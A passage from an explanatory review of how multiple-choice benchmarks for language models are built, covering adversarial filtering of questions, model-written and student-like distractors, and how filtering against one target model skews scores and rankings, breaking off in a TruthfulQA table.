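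Before an expert could submit a question, a program tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. It also tested text-only questions on o1-mini and o1-preview. An exact-match question was acceptable only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question was acceptable if at most one model got it right.

The filter allows one model to answer correctly because a model can guess right by luck. Suppose six models guess independently on a five-option question that none of them can answer. The chance that all six are wrong is 0.8⁶, or about 26%, so a rule that required every model to fail would reject about three-quarters of such questions. The chance that at most one is right is about 66%, so the filter still rejects about a third of them.

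Elsewhere, Phan and colleagues describe the multiple-choice rule slightly differently, as requiring models to do worse on average than random guessing. On a five-option question, guessing succeeds 20% of the time. If one of six models answers correctly, the average is 17% and the question passes under both descriptions. If one of four does, the average is 25% and the question passes only under the first.

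The program logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went to human reviewers with graduate degrees. The reviewers were told that a question that stumps models may not test advanced knowledge. At release, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues say the scores are low partly by design. The scores are above zero because models do not always repeat the same answer, and the organisers chose not to filter the questions again.

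Experts wrote the wrong options for the multiple-choice questions, and the models were used to select questions. But the experts saw the models' answers as they worked. When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the expert to change the question, for instance by altering the number of options. Prizes of $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500 gave experts a reason to keep trying.

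This kind of filter can let miskeyed items through, because if every model gives the true answer, the program counts every model as wrong. Human review could not reliably catch all of these items, because reviewers did not have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. After later audits and corrections, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers. That figure includes some ordinary disagreement about questions at the edge of a subject, so it does not measure the share of miskeyed items.

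### Models as writers of the distractors

Many benchmark builders now have language models write the distractors outright. The simplest method uses one model. *MMAR* (2025), a test of reasoning about sound, gave GPT-4o the question, the correct answer and supporting notes, and instructed it to write options that were plausible, false and grammatically similar to the correct answer.

MMLU-Pro used models both to filter questions and to write wrong options. Wang and colleagues gave the original MMLU to eight small models and discarded the 5,886 questions that more than four of them answered correctly. They added harder questions from other sources, then used GPT-4-Turbo to expand each question from four options to ten. The extra options reduce the gain from guessing. A model that can solve 60% of the questions and picks randomly on the rest would score about 70% with four options and 64% with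 ten.

A model asked for a wrong answer may write a correct one. Wang and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro look for distractors that were actually correct, and human experts checked those it flagged. They found 1,953 such cases in the questions from MMLU alone. After these distractors were removed, 17% of the 12,032 questions had fewer than ten options. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the distractors but gained no advantage from this, scoring 63.7% against GPT-4o's 72.6%. The new distractors alone can't explain the wider gap between these two models, because the questions also changed.

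Others have since built on MMLU-Pro. For *MMLU-Pro+* (2024), GPT-4o wrote a second correct answer to some questions, and the key became an option saying both answers are correct. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) describes MMLU-Robust, which adds plausible distractors in rounds to make the questions progressively harder.

A test builder can also collect wrong answers that models gave without being asked for wrong ones. These are the closest counterpart to Eedi's records of pupils' answers. *From Understanding to Generation* (Hangya, Küch and Gold, 2025) describes a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in which the wrong options are incorrect answers from language models. An option such as 14812 could enter a test this way.

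Hangya and colleagues also offer some evidence that distractors do not always need to be carefully designed. They tested whether multiple-choice scores rank small models in the same order as scores on freely written answers. On GSM8K, the agreement was equally strong whether the wrong options were written by a Llama model to be plausible or taken at random from the answers to other questions.

*Proof2Hybrid* goes furthest in dividing the work among models. Peng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Proof2Hybrid*, wanted to test advanced mathematics, where a problem often asks for a proof and has no single number as its answer. They took 1,100 definitions and proofs from the Stacks project, an open textbook of algebraic geometry, and first removed any that a panel of models judged poorly written. Then they produced distractors in three stages:

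1. Five models from different companies each wrote six subtly flawed versions of every text.
2. A random draw kept two of the six from each model, which gave up to ten versions per text once duplicates had gone.
3. Four stronger models judged each version three times, and the builders kept a version if between seven and ten of the 12 verdicts called it wrong.

A typical flaw replaces one technical condition in a proof with a weaker one. Using several writers reduces the influence of any one model's tendencies, and drawing at random from six makes it less likely that two models contribute the same flaw. The last stage excludes versions judged wrong in 11 or 12 verdicts because their flaws are too obvious. It also excludes versions judged wrong in six or fewer, since these may be correct after all or the judges may lack the information to decide.

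The benchmark has 456 items. Each has two correct texts and four flawed ones, all on different mathematical statements, and the test-taker has to find the correct two. There are 15 possible pairs, so a random guess succeeds about 7% of the time. The 11 models tested scored from 7.7% (DeepSeek-V3) to 61.4% (Gemini 2.5 Pro), but they all scored between 87.8% and 99.2% on MATH-500, an older mathematics test.

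Expert mathematicians audited the items and found that over 98.75% of the distractors were indeed wrong. Each item has four distractors, so about 5% of items have at least one faulty distractor, which matches the audit's figure for whole items.

The lower limit excludes some useful distractors, a loss that the audit could not reveal. When most verdicts miss a real flaw, the procedure discards that version because it can't distinguish it from a correct proof. These versions would have been the most informative distractors for finding weaknesses that the leading models share. Recovering them would require a mathematician to read the discarded versions, and Peng and colleagues designed the method to avoid needing one.

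### Rebuilding the test as models improve

One objection to all these methods is that the next model may not share the last one's weaknesses. Zellers and colleagues accepted this when they published HellaSwag, and proposed that benchmarks should "co-evolve" with models. Once models solve a dataset, its builders should make another in the same format, using the best available generator and discriminator. They would call the underlying task solved only when nobody can build a new version that models fail. According to their leaderboard, GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag in March 2023, just below the human score of 95.6%, so in their view a replacement was due.

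Phan and colleagues planned early for models nearing the top score on Humanity's Last Exam. They announced HLE-Rolling, a version that would receive corrections and new questions, so that researchers could switch to it when that happened.

The proposal depends on rebuilding being cheap, but only part of the process is cheap. The filtering loop can run again with a new model, but people still have to confirm that the key is right and the distractors are wrong. WinoGrande paid workers $0.40 per pair of sentences and $0.03 per check, or roughly $22,000 for its 77,000 questions. The prizes for Humanity's Last Exam came to $500,000 for a final set of 2,500 questions. Proof2Hybrid removes most of the human labour but relies on models to judge the distractors.

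Zellers and colleagues state that tests like HellaSwag also need a generator that makes mistakes people notice and the discriminator misses. As generators improve, more of their endings describe things that could well happen next, so those endings are no longer wrong answers. A benchmark builder could still find endings that models choose over the original caption, but people would choose them too.

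## Language models as writers of human-like wrong answers

The hybrid approach is to have a language model write distractors that imitate human mistakes. This is faster than collecting errors from people, and the mistakes to imitate stay the same as models improve, whereas errors taken from models quickly become outdated. A model that always adds fractions correctly can still offer 2/5 as a distractor for 1/2 + 1/3 if it has learned that pupils give this answer.

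The hard part of writing human-like wrong answers is knowing which of the many possible faulty rules people actually follow, and models often lack that knowledge. *Exploring Automated Distractor Generation for Math Multiple-choice Questions via Large Language Models* gives an example in which pupils must find the cube root of 216, which is 6. A model offered 648, for a pupil who multiplies by 3, and 2163, for a pupil who writes the 3 after the number. Somebody could make either error, but neither is common.

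### Prompting with solved items

One remedy is to show the model how people wrote distractors for similar questions. *Exploring Automated Distractor Generation* tests this on Eedi's mathematics items:

1. A program converts the new question, its key and a worked explanation into an embedding.
2. It finds the three solved items whose embeddings are closest.
3. These go into the prompt with their distractors and the feedback that a pupil sees after choosing each one.
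4. ChatGPT writes feedback for a possible error on the new question, and then the distractor to which that error leads.

Writing the feedback first makes the model name an error before it commits to an answer.

The main measure of success is proportional match, the share of the model's distractors that are identical to the human-written ones. If the human options are 2/5, 1/5 and 7/8 and the model writes 2/5, 3/5 and 1/6, the match is one third. Prompting with similar items scored 38.5% on 283 test items. GPT-4 scored 30.4% with instructions to imagine a pupil's faulty steps but no examples. It scored 27.2% when it could choose from 444 error descriptions that the researchers had written by hand, and 23.2% when a program chose errors on the same topic at random. The gap of only four points suggests that GPT-4 was poor at identifying which errors were common.

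The lowest score, 3.65%, came from using a model's own mistakes as distractors. The researchers trained ChatGPT to answer the questions, sampled up to 20 answers to each, and kept three wrong ones. Because the model had been trained to answer correctly, its remaining errors were mostly either close to the correct answer or unrelated to the question.

Prompting with similar items worked best when the prompt contained a near copy. The model reproduced all three human distractors on 28 items, and for 26 of these the prompt included an almost identical question with different numbers or names. When the researchers excluded examples on the same topic, the match with human distractors fell to 26.4%. The model was largely transferring errors that people had already identified, so a builder who has no solved items in a subject will gain much less from this method.

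Matching also undercounts good distractors. The researchers inspected 20 of the 78 items with no match and judged the model's distractors plausible in 14. In one, Craig and Isaac share some fruit, Isaac gets three-quarters, and the pupil must give the ratio with Isaac's part second. The correct answer is 1:3. The model offered 3:1, which a pupil would get by reversing the order. This counted as a failure because the human distractors were 1:4, 1:2 and 4:3.

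The measure can also give poor distractors a high score, because some human-written options are fillers. On the item about writing 0.6 as a fraction, 28% of pupils chose 6/10 and very few chose either of the other wrong options. A model that reproduced only the two fillers would score twice as high as one that reproduced only 6/10.

Experts can rate distractors without comparing them to a fixed list. In mathematics, two graduate students with teaching experience rated how likely pupils were to choose each distractor on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the human-written ones an average of 3.72 and the model's 2.68. Outside mathematics, raters can favour the model's distractors. In *Beyond Fine-Tuning*, Alhazmi, Sheng and Zhang (2026) used similar-item prompting with GPT-3.5 on six sets of science, general-knowledge and medical questions. The model's distractors overlapped with the originals by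 only about 15% to 24%, yet academics and doctors rated them as more difficult, at 3.51 against 3.28.

That comparison covers only 30 questions, and the original distractors may have been weak. The crowd workers who wrote the distractors in SciQ, one of these sets, were generally not subject experts (Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim, 2026, *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*). An expert's rating is also only a prediction of how students would respond.

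A builder can instead give the model evidence from the students who will take the test. In *Misconception-Aware Prompting Can Generate Authentic Analytical Multiple-Choice Questions*, Shimmei, Uto and colleagues (2026) had students answer open questions. A model then looked for common errors in the answers and wrote true and false statements to use as options. In real exams, these statements were closer in difficulty and discrimination to human-written statements than the ones ChatGPT wrote without the students' answers. *Tell Me Who Your Students Are* (2025), an earlier account of the method, reported that the resemblance was clearest for the false statements. However, an option can have the right difficulty without attracting students for the reason its writer had in mind.

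### Ranking candidates by what students choose

If models can think of errors but can't tell which are common, data on students' choices might help identify the common ones. In *Improving Automated Distractor Generation for Math Multiple-choice Questions with Overgenerate-and-rank*, Scarlatos, Feng and colleagues (2024) had a model write ten distractors for each item and kept the three that a second model, the ranker, scored highest.

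The ranker was trained first on Eedi's human-written distractors, then on pairs of distractors from the same question. The second stage used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to raise the probability of a preferred output relative to a rejected one. In each pair, the preferred distractor was the one more pupils had chosen. A candidate's score is the logarithm of the probability that the trained ranker gives it.

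On new pairs, the ranker identified the more popular distractor 65.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy rose to 74.3% when the shares of pupils choosing each distractor differed by more than ten percentage points. When GPT-4 wrote ten candidates, the ranker's top three had a match of 32.3%, compared with 18.3% for three chosen at random. But GPT-4 scored 31.1% when it wrote only three distractors, so most of the ranker's gain made up for the quality lost by asking for ten.

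To deal with fillers, Scarlatos and colleagues also weighted each match by popularity:

share of pupils who chose the matched distractors ÷ share who chose any distractor.

Suppose that 28% of pupils chose 6/10 and 1% chose each of the two fillers. A model that reproduces only 6/10 now scores 28 ÷ 30, or 93%, and one that reproduces only the fillers scores 7%. On this measure, ranking raised GPT-4's score from 35.0% to 36.9% and raised the score of Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, from 31.8% to 34.8%. A good distractor that pupils have never seen still scores nothing, because no pupil could have chosen it.

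Teachers' judgement only partly fills this gap. Scarlatos and colleagues had two mathematics teachers rank human-written distractors by quality. The teachers' rankings had a correlation of 0.27 with pupils' actual choices, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, compared with 0.30 for the ranker. The teachers also preferred the human-written distractors to the model's, but this comparison used 20 items on which the model had matched none of the human options, so its distractors had to be based on good errors that the human writer had not already used.

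Lee, Kim and Jo (2025), in *Generating Plausible Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions via Student Choice Prediction*, used a ranker to train the model that writes the distractors. Their data were computer-science questions from a South Korean learning platform, with the share of students who had chosen each option. The ranker takes a question, its correct answer and two distractors, writes why each distractor might tempt a student, and then picks the more tempting one. To train the ranker, they told GPT-4o which distractor students had preferred and had it write reasoning that led to that choice.

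GPT-4o then added three distractors to each question. The ranker predicted where each one would fall among the originals, whose order came from real choices. Lee and colleagues trained the generator to prefer distractors near the top of this combined order to those near the bottom.

On 60 pairs, the ranker was right 70% of the time, and two professors of data science were right 71.7% of the time. The ranker was close to expert level, but the experts were wrong on more than a quarter of the pairs.

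Lee and colleagues mostly used the same ranker to compare their generator with others. Those comparisons favour a generator that has learned to produce distractors the ranker scores highly, whether or not students would choose them. In a more independent test, 15 students answered 40 questions, each with one distractor from each of four models. They chose the generator's distractors 86 times, GPT-3.5's 82 times and GPT-4o's 45 times. The generator also had the highest discrimination index, at 0.212 against 0.162 for GPT-3.5. This index is the number of correct answers in the stronger group of students minus the number in the weaker group, divided by the size of one group. With only 15 students, both leads over GPT-3.5 are weak evidence that the generator's distractors are better.

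Even after a large trial that counted students' choices, somebody would still have to check that each distractor is wrong. Students may choose an option because it is ambiguous or partly correct.

### Following an error to its answer

A popular distractor is of little diagnostic use if it doesn't follow from the error its writer had in mind. *LOOKALIKE* (Parikh, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding 130% of 40, which is 52. A pupil who calculates 13% instead should answer 5.2, but a model told to make this error answered 12. That is 30% of 40, so an examiner would infer a different mistake.

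LookAlike trains a model to keep each distractor consistent with the error behind it. It uses 1,434 mathematics items in which teachers described the error behind each distractor.

1. Train a model to produce the distractor from the question and the description of the error.
2. Have it write several distractors for each error.
3. Treat an answer identical to the teacher's distractor as preferred, and any other answer as rejected.
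4. Train the model on these preferences, alternating with ordinary training on the teachers' distractors.
5. Collect new answers from the updated model and repeat.

For the 13% error, 5.2 would be the preferred answer and 12 the rejected one. The alternation in step 4 matters because Parikh and colleagues found that the model's output got worse when they trained it on preferences alone.

LookAlike reproduced the teacher's distractor 51.6% of the time, compared with 45.6% for DiVERT, an earlier method. A baseline that used a question's other human-written distractors as the rejected answers scored 51.4%, so the gain came from the preference training. Collecting the model's own mistakes added almost nothing to accuracy, but it lets a builder produce as many rejected answers as the training needs.

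These scores cannot be compared with the 38.5% for similar-item prompting, because here the model is given the error and only has to work out the wrong answer it leads to. Parikh and colleagues also trained a model for the reverse task of explaining a given distractor. Two people with teaching experience rated how well the explanations fitted, giving average scores of 0.81 to the teachers' explanations, 0.59 to LookAlike's and 0.40 to those of a model without preference training.

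### Reconstructing one student's reasoning

All these methods look for errors that many students share. *Tailoring Diagnostic Modeling to Individual Learners* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead tries to infer one student's errors from the wrong options that student has chosen before.

One of their examples uses Euler's formula for a connected graph drawn in the plane without crossing lines: vertices − edges + faces = 2. With 6 vertices and 8 edges there are 4 faces, but a student chose 12. The record shows the choice without the reasoning, so the method searches for a line of reasoning that ends at 12:

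1. The model begins to solve the problem. At each step it proposes one correct next step and two faulty ones. It can also stop early, as some students do.
2. It follows one branch until it reaches an answer.
3. The branch earns 1 point if the answer is the one the student chose, plus 0.2 times a plausibility score between 0 and 1, which the model itself assigns.
4. Every step on the branch receives credit for this reward. The next round favours steps that have earned high rewards or that the search has rarely tried.
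5. After 10 or 20 rounds, the method keeps the most plausible branch that ends at the student's choice.

This procedure is called Monte Carlo tree search, which board-game programs also use. A branch that reaches 12 with a plausibility of 0.5 scores 1.1 points. A perfectly plausible branch that ends elsewhere scores 0.2, which is still enough to guide the search before any branch has reached 12.

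In this reconstruction, the student misremembers the formula as faces = vertices + edges − 2, which gives 6 + 8 − 2 = 12. The model summarises such reconstructions for each concept and applies them to new questions. With 7 vertices and 12 edges, the faulty formula gives 17, which becomes the distractor, while the correct answer is 7.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on 1,361 students in six subjects. The model received an average of 49 earlier answers from each student and had to predict an average of 9 later wrong ones. With GPT-3.5, the method correctly predicted 21.0% of the students' wrong choices in school mathematics, compared with 15.6% for step-by-step prompting without the search. In discrete mathematics, the figures were 26.5% and 20.4%. On a sample of 40 discrete-mathematics students, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 40.4% with the search and 27.8% without it.

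A student's actual choice is a better target than a test writer's list, but students can choose only from the options given. If a student's misconception led to an answer that was not among them, the recorded choice may have been a guess, and a correct prediction of the misconception would count as a failure. Wu and colleagues also concede that the reconstructed reasoning may differ from the student's own. For example, doubling the 6 vertices also gives 12, but would lead to a different answer on the next question.

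In a trial with 30 students, one group answered questions with the standard distractors. The other group saw one distractor built for the individual student and two that the method predicted for many students. Both groups could also choose "None of the above". The second group chose a wrong option more often (21% against 12%) and "None of the above" less often (6% against 14%), so the new distractors as a set were more tempting. The evidence that the personal distractor matched the individual's misconception is weaker. It accounted for 40% of the wrong choices, compared with 33% for an even split among three distractors.

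Benchmark scores are comparable only if every model is given the same options, so a builder could not use a separate set for each model. Wu and colleagues report that their method can also produce distractors for a whole group, which would suit a benchmark better.

### Where the model's reasoning fails

The scores above show how often a model produces the desired distractor, but not what goes wrong when it doesn't. *Can LLMs Model Incorrect Student Reasoning?* (Zengaffinen, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) examines the reasoning that two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, wrote out while producing distractors for 429 Eedi problems. Its taxonomy of eight kinds of reasoning step is based on research on test writing and on the models' own text. The table applies the taxonomy to the paper's example problem, simplifying (6 + 9m)/3.

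| Step | What the model does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Task interpretation | Works out what the request requires | It needs two wrong answers |
| Correct answer reference | Solves the problem or recalls the solution | 2 + 3m |
| Error description | Names a mistake in general terms | Forgetting to divide both terms |
| Error simulation | Carries out the faulty procedure | Divides the 6 by 3 but leaves 9m alone |
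| Outcome instantiation | States a wrong answer | 2 + 9m |
| Plausibility check | Judges how likely students are to give it | 2 + 9m and 6 + 3m are equally likely |
| Final set curation | Selects the distractors | Takes one answer from each type of error |
| Reconsideration | Returns to an earlier decision | Asks whether there are other errors to consider |

Another model labelled these steps in 240 pieces of reasoning, and the researchers checked a sample of 32 by hand. DeepSeek worked out a full solution before proposing any distractor in 92.5% of cases, and GLM in 97.8%. In almost three-quarters of those cases for DeepSeek, and slightly more for GLM, the model then introduced an error at a particular step of the solution. Guides to test writing recommend much the same procedure. The models altered only the look of the correct answer, for instance by changing its sign, in about 3% of cases.

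Reasoning before answering also raised DeepSeek's match with the human distractors from 34% to 52%. Zengaffinen and colleagues then looked for the cause of the remaining failures.

They first checked whether DeepSeek could carry out an error it had been told to make. Its answer was faithful to the description in 92% of cases but matched Eedi's distractor for that error in only 62%, because one description can lead to several answers. For example, a pupil who forgets to divide both terms of (6 + 9m)/3 could write 2 + 9m or 6 + 3m. Exact matching therefore counted about three in ten of the answers as failures even though they followed the instruction.

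This is relevant to LookAlike, because Parikh and colleagues considered the step from error to answer the main bottleneck. DeepSeek-V3.2 is far larger and newer than the model they trained, which may explain part of the difference. Their measure also explains part of it, because only the teacher's answer counts as a match.

Unstructured reasoning was not clearly the cause either. A prompt that set out the steps in order raised the match from 52% to 55%, which was not statistically significant.

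Giving DeepSeek the correct answer raised the match significantly, from 52% to 56%. Zengaffinen and colleagues report this four-point increase as a relative gain of 8%. The correct answer helps because a misconception produces its wrong answer by changing one step of a correct solution, so a model that has the solution wrong will put the error in the wrong place. The ordered prompt did only one point worse, so the results are weak evidence for ranking one remedy above the other. But a benchmark builder already has the answer key and can supply it without extra work.

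Including the correct answer in the prompt made a larger difference for an earlier model. In *Exploring Automated Distractor Generation*, ChatGPT's match score fell from 34.0% to 21.2% when the prompts left it out. Later models solve school mathematics more reliably on their own, so they have less to gain from having the answer in the prompt.

The last possible cause is selection. In 30 problems with a low match, the models discarded an average of 0.97 wrong candidates per problem that followed from a plausible error. Zengaffinen and colleagues conclude that the models are too cautious when they choose the final set. They may be right, but showing that the discarded candidates were better than the ones the models kept would require data on students' choices.

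### Choosing an error and inventing one

Whether a model can write human-like wrong answers without human data depends on how far it already shares students' errors, and the evidence on this seems to conflict. Liu and colleagues found that when models answer wrongly, they choose the distractor students choose most often at a rate above chance. Model size made little difference to this rate. The smallest Qwen model got 1,781 of the 3,202 questions wrong and chose the students' favourite in 52% of those cases, while the largest got 435 wrong and chose it in 59%. Liu and colleagues suggest using small models as a cheap source of distractors, since they make many errors and these resemble students' errors.

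Zotos and colleagues had five models write distractors for factual questions from two university courses, biopsychology and immunopharmacology, and from SciQ. The models often wrote the same distractors as one another, but these generally differed from the human-written ones. The university questions were private, so the models could not have learned their human-written options in training.

The two results are compatible because choosing among given errors is easier than inventing them. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, each question already had three wrong options, so a model that picked one of them at random would agree with students a third of the time. A slight ability to recognize tempting errors is enough to beat that rate. A model that writes its own distractors has to find the same few errors among countless possible wrong answers, where random choice would almost never succeed.

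Other results fit this explanation. Liu and colleagues measured weaker agreement when the models were not shown the options side by side. *Exploring Automated Distractor Generation* used a model's own wrong answers as distractors, and fewer than 4% matched the human ones. But DeepSeek produced the human distractor in 62% of cases when it was given the error to make.

The two studies also compare models with different groups of people. Liu and colleagues used students' choices, while Zotos and colleagues used distractors listed by test writers, who predict students' choices imperfectly. Zotos and colleagues also counted only identical distractors as matches and used a plain prompt that did not mention misconceptions. A factual question can have many reasonable wrong answers, so two good lists may have none in common. To settle the matter, researchers could mix model-written and human-written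 distractors in the same items and count how often students and models choose each.

Until then, the safest way to use a hybrid is to take errors that people have been recorded making and have the model work out the answer each error gives on a new question. This keeps most of the saving in labour, because one recorded misconception can supply distractors for many items. It helps less in subjects where nobody has recorded the errors.

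### How common the options are in text

Zotos and colleagues also studied a shortcut that arises when the correct answer is a more common topic in text than the distractors. People have written far more about Paris than about Tallinn or Antananarivo, so a test-taker who always chose the most familiar of these three options would pick Paris without reading the question.

One study measured how prevalent each option was by retrieving the five Wikipedia passages closest in meaning to the options, without using the question. Each passage counted toward the option it most resembled, and the option with the most passages was considered the most prevalent. With human-written distractors, always choosing that option beat guessing by 0.9 to 9.0 percentage points, depending on the question set.

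Model-written distractors did not reliably remove the shortcut of choosing the most prevalent option. With distractors from three Qwen models, its advantage over guessing ranged from about zero to 14 percentage points. With those from Gemma and GPT-OSS, the advantage was close to zero or negative, and on SciQ the most prevalent option was correct only about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A test-taker who noticed this could do better than guessing by avoiding that option.

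People probably don't benefit much from the shortcut. Zotos and colleagues showed 106 participants only the options and asked which one most people would recognise. Participants did not favour the more prevalent options, and on some sets they favoured the less prevalent ones. In the university exams, the key's prevalence, measured without the question, was also unrelated to how many students answered correctly. Language models learn from such text, so they may be more sensitive to prevalence than people are, but these results do not show that models use it to answer. A builder can run the same check on new items and replace distractors that make the key stand out.

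## Whether filtering against one model is fair to the others

A benchmark builder who has good distractors may still want to drop the items that are easy for current models. If the builder chooses which items to keep by what one model gets wrong, that model starts the new test at a disadvantage. The filter also affects other models, some more than others.

### What the filter does to two equal models

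Suppose that models A and B each answer 700 of 1,000 items correctly, and that they both fail 180 of the same items.

| | B solves | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solves | 580 | 120 | 700 |
| A fails | 120 | 180 | 300 |

A builder who filters against model A keeps the 300 items in the lower row. Model A now scores 0%, while model B solves 120 of them, or 40%. If the builder had filtered against B instead, A would have scored 40% and B 0%. The models did equally well on the full test, so the 40-point gap reflects the builder's choice of which model to filter against.

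B's score on the filtered test is

1 − (items both models fail ÷ items A fails) = 1 − 180/300 = 40%.

B's score on the items A failed is one minus the share of those items that B also fails, whichever wrong option it picks. If B's errors were unrelated to A's, B would fail about 30% of the 300 items, or about 90, and score about 70%, as it did on the full test. It scores 30 points lower because it tends to fail the same items as A.

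Removing A from the leaderboard does not solve the problem. Suppose a third model, C, solves 600 of the 1,000 items, and its errors are unrelated to A's. It then scores 60% on the 300. C was 10 points behind B on the full test and is now 20 points ahead, although the builder tested neither of them while filtering.

A's score of 0% holds only if A always gives the same answers. Many models choose their words partly at random, so a model may fail an item once but usually get it right. Suppose A always solves 600 items, always fails 200, and solves each of the other 200 half the time. It still solves 700 on average. A filter based on one attempt keeps the 200 items that A always fails and about 100 that it happened to fail. On its next attempt, A solves about 50 of those 100 and scores about 17%.

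The builder can reduce the effect of luck by asking A each question five times, but the result depends on which questions the builder then keeps. Keeping only the questions that A fails all five times leaves about 206, and A scores 1.5% on its next attempt. Dropping only the questions that A solves all five times leaves about 394, and A scores 25%. The first rule selects questions that A consistently gets wrong, while the second also keeps many that A can solve. B's score will also differ between the two tests, because B may share A's consistent errors more often than its occasional ones.

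### How far models share their errors

How unfair filtering against one model is to the others depends on how much the models' errors overlap. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models both failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the corresponding figures were 42% and 13%.

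These figures cover only the items that both models fail. In the example above, A and B both fail 180 items, and an agreement rate of 60% would mean that they pick the same wrong option on 108 of them. The rate leaves out the 120 items that A fails and B solves, so it is not the share of A's errors that B repeats. It is more directly relevant to a builder who selects options instead of items, since the distractors that most attract A will often attract B too.

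Kim and colleagues found that models agreed more on their errors when they had the same developer, the same base architecture or a similar size. Even after allowing for these factors, more accurate models agreed more on their errors. Filtering against a leading model is therefore likely to lower the scores of related models and other leading models the most.

It can also be hard to know which models are related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 picked the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both failed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A benchmark builder who excluded only the target developer's models from a comparison could miss a case like this.

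In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) had 38 models answer the items of ten benchmarks five times each, giving up to 25 pairs of answers per item for any two models. Among the pairs with at least one wrong answer, they counted those in which both models gave the same wrong answer. They then corrected for how strongly each item's wrong answers attracted the other 36 models, so that 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means the maximum possible.

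The study also measured how differently the models write, using answers to separate open-ended prompts. Texts that share patterns compress better together, so poor joint compression suggests that the models write differently. The corrected agreement averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs of models and 0.086 for the least similar, so even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would produce.

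On all ten benchmarks, models with less similar writing tended to share fewer errors, after controlling for the models' ability and how similar their answers were in meaning. The relationship was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22. A benchmark builder could use differences in writing to guess which models a filter will penalize most, but the relationship is too weak to use for correcting their scores.

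### Eighteen models take turns as the target

In 2021, Phang and colleagues directly tested the effect of the target model. They used 18 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, from the families that then led the leaderboards, including BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa. Two of the four datasets, MNLI and SNLI, test understanding of how one sentence relates to another, and the other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, are multiple-choice tests of common sense. They filtered the datasets against each model in turn, then evaluated all 18 models on every filtered version.

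The filter was a version of AFLite, which removes items whose answers weak classifiers can predict from a model's embeddings. Phang and colleagues trained the classifiers only on each dataset's training items, then applied the same threshold to the test items. The copy of the model that supplied the embeddings and the copy that took the test were also fine-tuned separately, so they shared only their pretraining. A penalty for the model used for filtering would therefore show that the filter selects for weaknesses that persist across separate fine-tuning runs.

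Filtering against a stronger target model generally made the tests harder for all models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% after filtering against the strongest DeBERTa model. Guessing would give about 33%. Scores on the common-sense tests fell less, and most models stayed far above chance. But the weakest models' scores rose slightly on three of the datasets as the target got stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models may get some items right that stronger ones miss.

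The ranking of the models depended on which model the test was filtered against, even excluding each model's result on the test filtered against itself. Stronger models still tended to rank higher on the common-sense tests, but filtering against the strongest models badly distorted the ranking on MNLI and SNLI.

One explanation is that the filter favours some models. Another is that it leaves items on which most models are close to guessing, so their order is a matter of luck. With the strongest targets, all the scores on MNLI and SNLI fell between about 35% and 45%. If 18 models were evenly spread over those ten points, adjacent models would differ by about 0.6 points. On a test of 1,000 items, the random error in each score would be about 1.5 points, which is enough to change the order. Both explanations may be partly right, and neither gives a reason to trust the ranking.

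When Phang and colleagues filtered against a model, that model usually fell several places in the ranking, except for the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall. Luck can't explain this, because random changes would have moved some of the targeted models up, and none rose.

People also disagreed most on the surviving items. Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI test item, and the datasets included an item only if at least three chose the same label. Agreement was high on the items that AFLite removed in its first round, but among the survivors it fell as the target model got stronger. Items with low agreement could be difficult, ambiguous or miskeyed, and the labels alone don't show which.

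Contested items affect the comparison between models because the answer key records only the majority's choice. A model that picks the other label gets no credit, even if two of the five annotators chose it too. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for these items and asking models to predict how the annotators' answers split.

They also examined two tests for which people wrote questions while a model tried to answer them. ANLI, a sentence-pair test like SNLI, used BERT-Large as the target in its first round and RoBERTa-Large in the next two. In those two rounds, most models scored at about chance, the largest DeBERTa models scored above it, and RoBERTa-Large scored well below it. AdversarialQA, a reading test, was also slightly harder for its targets than for other models. This evidence is weaker than that from the filtering experiments because there were only two targets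 to examine.

These effects may differ in size on current benchmarks. The models of 2021 had extra training on each dataset, and AFLite filtered by their embeddings, whereas recent builders usually filter by a chatbot's answers. But the example with A and B applies to any target, so the same kind of penalty should still occur.

Phang and colleagues recommend evaluating a wide range of models and never using a model's score to show how hard a test is if the test was filtered against that model. By this standard, the low launch scores of GPT-4o and o1 on Humanity's Last Exam were poor measures of its difficulty, because both models had been used to filter its questions.

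### What the filter cost GPT-3 on TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA, a well-known benchmark, allows an estimate of the penalty because it filtered only 437 of its 817 questions against the largest GPT-3, using the standard prompt. All the wrong answers are human-derived, so any extra penalty for GPT-3 comes from the filter.

Lin and colleagues report each model's average truth score on all 817 questions and on the 380 unfiltered ones. The judges' label for each answer gave it a mark from 0 for false to 1 for true, with values in between such as 0.9 for "mostly true". The score on the filtered questions follows from the two published averages:

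filtered score = (817 × score on all − 380 × score on unfiltered) ÷ 437.

For the target, this gives (817 × 0.209 − 380 × 0.284) ÷ 437 = 0.144. The table shows the same calculation for some other combinations of model and prompt.

| Model and prompt | All 817 | 380 unfiltered | 437 filtered (calculated) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, standard prompt (the target) | 0.209 | 0.284 | 0.144 | 0.140 |
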